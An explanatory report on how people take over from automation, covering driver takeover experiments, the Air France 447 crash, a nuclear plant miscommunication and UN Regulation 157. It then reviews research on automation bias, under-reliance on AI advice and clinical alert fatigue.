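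A recent simulator experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute shows how much one driver can matter. The researchers gave each of 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation one of three briefings, which either contained only basic instructions, explained how the system worked, or emphasised its limits. After 15 minutes of automated driving at about 80 km/h, the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to cope.

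| Briefing | Median takeover time | Mean | Slowest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 2.7 s | 3.7 s | 22.9 s |
| How the system works | 2.1 s | 2.1 s | 3.0 s |
| The system's limits | 2.8 s | 2.9 s | 5.0 s |

Without the slowest driver, the mean for the basic group would have been 2.5 seconds. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers about 500 metres in 22.9 seconds.

The only statistically reliable difference was between the second and third briefings. Drivers who had learned how the system worked also looked at its display more, which may have helped them respond. The researchers had expected the briefing about limits to produce the fastest reactions, but it may have done little because it described bad weather and poor visibility, which the simulated drive didn't include. Trust in the automation rose by similar amounts in all three groups, and drivers whose trust rose more reported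 slightly more mind-wandering. With at most 21 drivers in a group and one takeover each, the experiment can't show whether any briefing prevents the rare very slow response.

Rare failures to take over in time matter across a large fleet. If drivers fail once in every thousand takeover requests, a fleet that issues 100,000 requests a day will have about 100 failures a day, even if the average driver responds quickly.

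### What a hand on the wheel shows

Liang and colleagues distinguish conscious control from physical readiness, such as having a hand on the wheel, which a car can easily detect. They cite studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different takeover situations. This suggests that the movement is largely a reflex, because it should take longer in a complicated situation if it depended on understanding.

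Researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. This threshold excludes smaller movements, but a panicked swerve would still meet it. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found quick but hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time. A glance at the mirror before changing lane is better evidence that the driver understands the situation, though a driver can look straight at a truck without realising that it has stopped.

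### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 took manual control within seconds but never understood what the aircraft was doing. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit while he rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

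The loss of reliable airspeed readings also changed the control law, the rules the aircraft's computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The new law had no such protection. A pilot who missed the change could have believed pulling back on the stick was still safe, which would be a case of mode confusion.

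One co-pilot announced he had the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never discussed it. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but this pilot mostly kept pulling it up. At one point he said the aircraft seemed to be going very fast, and French investigators thought he might have mistaken the noise and shaking for signs of excessive speed.

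The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up. The stall warning had stopped because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

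An analyst using France's method would ask why pulling the nose up seemed right to the pilot. Part of the answer is that the stall warning fell silent in a deep stall, and the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The pilots had a few minutes, far longer than any driver in the takeover studies, but misleading feedback kept them from regaining an accurate understanding of the situation. They could have kept the aircraft flying by holding its pitch and engine power steady until the probes cleared. An abrupt handover is safer if the person knows a simple action that works even before they fully understand what went wrong.

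### Arkansas Nuclear One

At the Arkansas Nuclear One power plant, two people believed a handover had taken place when it hadn't. A draft notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Beaulieu (2010) circulated in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, describes the event. On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 was running at about 20% power after refuelling, but its neutron detectors indicated about 30%. Technicians were going to correct the detectors. The automatic control system used the detector readings to move the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power, so the procedure required an operator to switch rod control to manual first.

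A technician told the operator, "We are ready to place ICS [the integrated control system] to manual." The operator replied, "ICS is in manual," but rod control stayed in automatic. The technician may have meant the remark as a request, and the operator may have heard it as a status check.

When the technicians turned the detector readings down, the control system responded as if the reactor had lost power. It withdrew control rods for 38 seconds, which raised the real power. The operators didn't have time to finish diagnosing the problem and intervene. A separate protection system, set to trip at 50%, shut the reactor down when the indicated power reached 49.55%, according to NRC's *Unit 1 Experienced an Automatic Reactor Trip During an NI Calibration* (2010).

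The draft notice attributes the event to a failure to follow the procedure, miscommunication, the lack of a prior briefing and poor supervision. These causes suggest better discipline as the remedy. Requiring the operator to read the rod control switch's position aloud would also help, because "ICS is in manual" can sound like confirmation even if nobody has looked. An interlock that blocked the calibration while the rods were in automatic would not depend on what anyone said.

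No AI was involved, but an AI controller could fail in the same way if an engineer altered one of its inputs believing it was disconnected. The failed handover in Arkansas ended safely because another machine could shut down the reactor without waiting for a person.

### UN Regulation 157 and the unaided stop

International rules for cars now require a similar fallback. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within a lane at Level 3. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

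While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures, and the driver must always be able to override it. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and deliberate movement. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, it must request one as soon as it detects the problem. It then switches off films and other entertainment on the car's own screens and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds.

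If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start immediately after a severe failure. Before the system switches off because the driver has taken hold of the wheel, it must also confirm that the driver is attentive. This check is sensible, although a camera can only detect where the driver is looking.

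At the higher speed limit of 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop at the moderate braking the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. Few car sensors can reliably detect a stopped truck more than 500 metres away, so the car, unlike the one in the earlier example, has to keep driving itself during the ten seconds and brake for the truck if necessary.

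The reason to have a car stop unaided is that some drivers are slow to take over. Better warnings and training may shorten the typical takeover time, but they can't guarantee that a sleeping or ill driver will respond. A machine that can reach a safe state alone doesn't depend on that response, but a safe state can be hard to find. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind, so it helps if the car can change lanes and reach the hard shoulder. Pausing an opioid pump usually protects a patient's breathing but may leave the patient in pain. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its automation has to keep it stable for as long as possible while the crew works out what is wrong.

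### When an AI agent returns a long task

An AI agent may work for hours before it hands a task back, and the user may have seen nothing since setting the goal. A driver taking over from an automated car can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but this user needs to know what happened earlier, including what the agent tried, what it assumed and what it left half done.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. Three hours in, it merges customers who have the same name and postcode, treating them as duplicates. After six hours, it has moved 60% of the records, meets an error and asks whether to skip the faulty records and continue. A user who answers only that question will approve the rest of the job without discovering the wrongly merged records.

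Software can often be paused during a handover, unlike a moving car. If nothing else changes while the agent is stopped, the user can take all afternoon to understand the situation. But the user may approve without doing so, because approving takes a second and reading six hours of history takes much longer. If customers keep placing orders during the pause, the old and new databases will diverge, and the user will again have limited time to decide.

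There is little direct evidence on how well people take over from agents in the middle of a task. The driving studies measure how many seconds drivers take to respond to a scene they can see, so their times don't apply here. More relevant is research on interrupted programmers by Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber, who analysed 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers started editing again within a minute in only about a tenth of them. Those programmers were returning to their own work, whereas someone who takes over from an agent has no memory of the work to recover and would probably need at least as long.

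The timing condition still offers some guidance for design. An agent should stop at points where the work is consistent, such as after a complete batch of records, and before any irreversible step. It should hand over a list of completed changes, unfinished changes and untested assumptions. Separate software should also log the agent's actions, because the agent may leave out the assumption that was wrong. Researchers could test the list and the log by giving developers half-finished tasks with a planted error in the completed part, then comparing how many find the error with the list, the log or both.

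## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what the machine misses

A user who takes back a half-finished task from an AI agent may have plenty of time to check it and still approve records that the agent merged wrongly. Psychologists have studied this kind of acceptance since the early 1990s, when Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

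### Omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Shutting down the good engine was a commission error. On the ward, a nurse makes an omission error by walking past a patient with blue lips because the screen shows no warning, and a commission error by following the software's advice to pause the pump of a patient who is awake, in pain and breathing well.

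Commission errors are easier to design against than omission errors because they start with a message on a screen, where a designer can add a reason, a confidence level or a reminder to check. When the system misses a problem, it shows no message, so the designer has nothing to attach a reminder to.

### When following the machine is reasonable

A person can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose software that monitors breathing is right about 95 patients in 100, and a nurse working alone is right about 85. If the nurse can't tell which five patients the software gets wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, even though the nurse will still be wrong about those five. But suppose three of the five are sitting up and chatting while the screen shows that their breathing is failing. A nurse who looked at the patients could catch those three errors and be right about 98. A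 nurse who follows the screen without looking, or who looks and follows it anyway, shows automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person could have recognised the contrary evidence with the expertise their role requires and without unreasonable effort. A nurse who misses the evidence because they have 40 patients and no time to visit any of them is overworked rather than biased, and the workload is a problem for the hospital to fix.

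Trust is an attitude towards the machine, and a nurse can trust the software a great deal and still check it. Complacency is a failure to monitor, which shows up when people detect fewer malfunctions than they would under manual control. A complacent nurse may make no errors for a year if the software makes none. Romeo and Conti (2025), however, use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, and note that researchers are divided on whether to separate them.

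People also follow machines to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because it reduced their own professional risk. To reduce this kind of reliance, the courts would have to change what happens to a judge who departs from the tool's score, since these judges were not mistaken about the tool's reliability.

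### Why a group without the machine is needed

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how often people miss or follow them. This count is hard to interpret alone, because some people would have made the same mistake without the machine. In the engine-fire study, the automated checklist accounts for at most the 50-point difference between the two groups of pilots, not the full 75%.

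Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

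Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so the correct response was to follow the gauges and map whenever the aid disagreed with them. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided group's score on the wrong-direction events is inferred from its total.

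| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong directions | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of its wrong directions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took this gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, because they got 11 more events right when the aid worked and only six fewer when it didn't.

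The balance depends on how often the aid is wrong, which here was 12 events in 100. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20. The calculation also treats every event as equally important. An aid that catches 11 minor gauge readings but causes one crash does more harm than good, so a safety analyst needs to know which errors people follow as well as how many.

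Findings on automation bias also depend on what the automated advice is compared with. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert and found no sign that people followed the algorithm more. That result provides little evidence about whether either kind of advice made decisions worse than no advice would have.

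Another method is to record a person's own judgement, then show them the machine's advice and see whether they switch. A switch from wrong to right is called a positive consultation, and a switch from right to wrong a negative one. Rosbach and colleagues used this method with 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experts made 560 estimates with AI help and in 67 of them adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38. These negative consultations make up 7% of all the estimates, but experts who have already committed to an answer may be less likely to follow the AI than those who see its answer first.

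### Shortcut, overtrust or divided attention

One of three competing explanations of the bias is that people tend to save effort, so they use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves. If so, people who make commission errors will often not have looked at the contrary evidence. Lyell and colleagues found signs of this among 120 final-year medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. One suggested reason was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the error.

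A second explanation is overtrust, in which people trust the machine more than its performance warrants. They may look at the evidence, understand it and follow the machine anyway. Klingbeil and colleagues tested this in a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among players who thought the stranger very probably would not cooperate, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

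The third explanation is divided attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. People with several tasks focus on the ones that seem to need attention, and a machine that usually works does not seem to need it. Parasuraman and Manzey also described both phenomena as results of overtrust, so they did not treat attention and trust as strict alternatives. They expected more bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis, and they listed workload, time limits and accountability among the other influences.

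The results from Skitka's students support more than one explanation. On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94% reliable at both announcing events and giving directions. They still followed two-thirds of its wrong directions, so too high an opinion of the aid can't be the whole explanation. But students who thought the aid gave more wrong directions made fewer errors of both kinds, which suggests that trust did matter. (The text of Skitka's report states the opposite conclusion, but the correlations in its table support this one.) Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

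Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias either. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, found the bias in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan or a heart trace. Romeo and Conti conclude from the same review that the difficulty of checking the machine's answer matters more than the number of tasks. In Rosbach's study of pathologists, time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

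Jovchevski and colleagues use this evidence to separate "weak" automation bias, in which people never check, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know of the contrary evidence and still defer. A sceptic could object that the pathologists who switched were unsure of themselves, which would make deferring reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the machine's performance matters, regardless of how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has seen few applicants with irregular incomes, yet defers to it about one of them. The loan officer is clearly biased, but it is harder to show that the pathologists were. They made 29 good switches and 38 bad ones, so deferring did not help them on average, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm.

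The explanations suggest different remedies. Making the gauges easier to read would help someone who never looked, but not someone who looked and believed the machine. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because they argue that it misdescribes several different mechanisms and leads organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which don't address all of them.

### Slow review

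Stein (2026) argues that slow document review has its own form of automation bias, even though people can do it at their own pace.

Suppose a lawyer has a day to check an AI's summary of a 200-page contract. The summary lists 12 obligations, and the lawyer checks each one against the contract and finds it accurate. But the AI left out a thirteenth, a late-delivery penalty on page 143. Despite checking carefully, the lawyer has made an omission error by looking only where the summary pointed. More time would help only if the lawyer spent it reading the whole contract, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

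A file showing that a lawyer spent six hours on a review looks like proof of independent judgement, while a nurse who accepted an alert in two seconds has no such evidence to point to. A better test of such judgement would be to leave a clause out of some summaries and compare how often lawyers find it with and without the summary.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

The best evidence about clinicians comes from a trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions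 from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw an image highlighting what had influenced the AI, as an explanation of its predictions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
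| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased AI lowered accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard AI raised it. If a hospital had a mix of both kinds of case, AI without explanations would lower average accuracy once it was biased for more than about one patient in five. With explanations, the threshold would be about one in three, though the trial's margins of error make both figures rough.

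AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the same trial, although it gives the number of participants as 572, so it is not a second result. It reports that two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They may therefore have had no reason to look for a pattern in its errors, and they had little chance to notice one because each saw only three biased cases. They also worked from written cases and could not go back to the bedside, so the trial can't show how many errors clinicians would catch in practice.

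Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from following wrong advice. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced group classified 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, so these drops don't show how many of the same cases the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion. Jovchevski and colleagues warn against generalising about experience, since a 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

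### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

In other experiments, people use good advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions in the study have no definitive test.

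The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their estimates moved towards them. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. AI help also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

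Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. An invented example shows how these mistakes combine.

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports 50%. Starting from the same 20%, it too must have found evidence with a strength of four. A radiologist who treats that evidence as independent would calculate

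final odds = odds from own reading × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

where w is the weight given to the AI. Full weight is 1, and a radiologist who ignores the AI uses 0. This radiologist gives it half weight, so the odds become 1 × 4^0.5 = 2 to 1, or 67%.

Whether 67% is too high or too low depends on what the AI saw.

| What the AI's 50% came from | Correct answer | Full weight, assuming independence | Half weight, assuming independence |
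|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| A separate sign that the radiologist overlooked | 80% | 80% | 67% |

If the AI's output is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist has counted the shadow one and a half times. If it is based on a separate sign, the radiologist has given that sign too little weight. The screen shows 50% in both cases. Training radiologists to give the AI full weight would fix the second case and make the first worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI's help would always improve people's decisions if their only error were giving it too little weight, but that wrongly assuming its evidence is independent of their own can make their decisions worse.

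This helps reconcile the experiment with Jabbour's. If people move partway towards whatever the AI advises and can't tell good advice from bad, they will lose some of the benefit of good advice and suffer some of the harm from bad advice. A clinician can therefore rely too little on the AI when its advice is good and too much when it is bad, without changing how they use it.

### Fact-checkers and officials

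Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found under-reliance again when online participants judged whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, people with its advice were less accurate than the AI alone. The cause differed from that in the radiology study. Participants gave the AI roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own knowledge, so telling them how accurate the AI was would not have solved the problem. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this did little damage.

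People may also follow advice selectively. In the second of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three Dutch experiments, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a social group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to find childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

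Selective adherence would be easy to miss in ordinary monitoring. Officials who accept 70% of an algorithm's fraud warnings may appear healthily sceptical even if they accept 90% of warnings about one ethnic group and 50% of equally well-founded warnings about another. To detect this, an agency has to compare acceptance rates for similar cases across groups.

### A pairing that works

A large trial of breast screening in Sweden suggests that people and AI should work together on diagnosis, though the results discussed so far could suggest otherwise. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's full results in *The Lancet*. About 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI estimated the risk from each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist usually then read the images, or two if the risk was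 high.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without causing more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

This trial is stronger evidence about practice than the experiments with written cases or old X-rays, because it followed real patients and counted the cancers that screening missed. It doesn't rule out automation bias, and some of the Swedish radiologists may well have passed over a tumour because the AI gave the image a low score. But the arrangement as a whole still found more cancers than two radiologists working without AI. This may be partly because the AI selected the images most likely to need a second reading, so the benefit didn't depend entirely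 on each radiologist weighing its advice correctly.

### Explanations and warnings

Regulators have called for AI outputs to come with explanations so that users can catch errors. In Jabbour's trial, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanation images clearly showed that the AI was focusing on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, instead of the cause of breathing failure.

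Explanations may also do harm by making a machine seem competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people estimate price categories using AI advice, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced the advice. The explanations directly reduced switches from right to wrong answers. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence and made people feel it was more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more such switches. The experiment randomised the explanations but not the trust or sense of responsibility, so the indirect harm is less certain than the direct benefit.

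Romeo and Conti reached a similar view after reviewing 35 studies. They found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that technical explanations can mislead inexperienced users in particular. Greater effort to verify the AI's answer did reduce the bias. An explanation that helps someone check the answer is therefore more likely to reduce it than a general account of how the AI works. For example, a contract summary could link each line to the clause behind it, although the links wouldn't reveal a clause that the summary left out.

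Warnings are easy to give, and one kind has some experimental support. In a second experiment with the flight task, Skitka varied the training of 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The aid again gave wrong directions six times. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of them. Those told that they must check every direction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. This is a useful reduction, but they still followed more than 40% of the wrong directions, and the warning had no effect on omission errors.

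Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every direction nor adding a second person affected either kind of error. The second person also had to work through multiplication problems, so a colleague with nothing else to do might still help. But a nurse or co-pilot who is supposed to provide a second check usually has other work too.

### Accountability and judging first

Accountability can reduce these errors, depending on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than people who had to answer only for how well they tracked the target, or for nothing at all.

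A hospital could apply this by reviewing diagnoses for accuracy, whether or not the doctor followed the AI. Requiring a written justification only from doctors who reject the AI's advice makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which encourages automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues warn of this effect. Accuracy reviews take more work than override reports, because someone has to find out what was wrong with the patient.

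Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think, such as delaying the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A hospital that introduced them would have to expect complaints and workarounds.

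Experts may gain less from judging first. In one version of the radiology experiment, participants assessed each patient before seeing the AI's prediction, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. Rosbach's pathologists had also formed their own judgements first, yet they still abandoned 38 correct ones. Judging first is practical only when a person would have examined the case anyway. A nurse can't form an independent opinion of every patient the software doesn't flag without losing the time the software saves.

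### Forced reflection and practice with failures

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to interrupt users' deference to automated advice. A "reflection machine" would prompt users to think critically about their decision, for example by asking a nurse what they would expect to see at the bedside if the alert were wrong. A "defeater" would give a specific reason to doubt the output, such as "the finger sensor has slipped twice in the past hour", and require the user to consult other evidence. They recommend these tools for tasks without tight time limits, because both deliberately slow people down.

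The defeater looks more promising for the ward because it appears only when there is a known reason for doubt. A question attached to every alert would probably become another box to click. But the software can show a defeater only for weaknesses it can detect, and Jabbour's biased AI would have shown none unless its developers had already discovered the bias.

People can also learn from seeing a machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. More checking did not prevent every commission error, and the sample was small. Unlike Bye's idea of mixing bad advice into live operation, this training puts no patient or plant at risk. It takes time, and instructors have to choose realistic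 failures, because a radiologist who practises with absurd suggestions may not learn to catch plausible ones.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by giving many cases entirely to the AI or entirely to a person. In their calculations from the radiology data, this was the best choice for most patients because radiologists were so poor at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment. If radiologists could learn to do this correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both the AI and a radiologist assess their case.

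Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the idea on fact-checking. They first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence and used the results to predict how five arrangements would perform. When they ran all five, each prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its advice. Withholding the advice in those cases made almost no difference. When people had to make every decision, they did clearly better if they saw the AI's assessment.

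The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still give people some of the statements, though far fewer. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The value of a human check can therefore shrink as models improve, at least in tasks where the person has no information of their own, such as the patient history a radiologist may have.

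Dividing cases between the AI and doctors has a serious drawback when the AI is confidently wrong, because nobody then reviews its mistakes. If an AI confidently diagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80 for no good reason, their cases would never reach the doctors who might have noticed. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors read a random sample of the automated cases that includes enough patients from each age group, without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI handled 10,000 cases and was wrong in 2% of them, a sample of 500 would contain about ten of its errors.

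## Alert fatigue and the overriding of AI flags

Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine, but they also dismiss most software alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts. Clinicians overrode (rejected or dismissed) between 46% and 96% of the alerts, depending on the study. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many alerts that required no action. Whether the overrides endanger patients depends on how many of the alerts were right, and when a condition is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts.

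### Why most alerts are false

Suppose software monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous condition. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. Its false-positive rate is 10%, so it also flags 98 of the 980 patients who don't have the condition. A nurse who answers all 114 alerts will find that about 86% of them are false.

The general formula is

share of true alerts = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

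where p is the share of patients with the condition, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, 47% of the alerts would be true. If only five had it, 4% would be. The same software could therefore be credible in intensive care and a nuisance on an ordinary ward.

The share also depends on the threshold, the risk score at which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the same 20 sick patients.

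| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alerts | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 3% | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 30% | 313 | 19 | 6% |

The low threshold misses the fewest patients, only one, but it produces almost three times as many alerts as the medium threshold, so nurses may act on a smaller share of them. If they acted on 75% of alerts at the medium threshold and 30% at the low one, they would help 12 patients at the medium threshold and about six at the low one. To help 12 at the low threshold, they would have to act on at least 63% of its alerts, true and false alike.

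### Overload, distrust or good judgement

Nurses may ignore an alert because they have too many to process, because false alarms have taught them to distrust the system, or because they correctly judge that it doesn't matter for the patient. Reducing the number of alerts they receive at once addresses the overload, while restoring trust requires a system that is right more often. Nurses who correctly dismiss irrelevant alerts aren't showing fatigue and don't need to change.

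Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for signs of overload in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

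Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although in an earlier study they cite, responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues' results could reflect either overload or good judgement, because a clinician who has already considered a reminder may be right to dismiss it the second time, and the researchers did not check which reminders were relevant.

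Staff also show signs of distrusting alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or deliberately turned them off. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they had no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

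The three explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Overload | People miss true alerts mainly when several arrive together |
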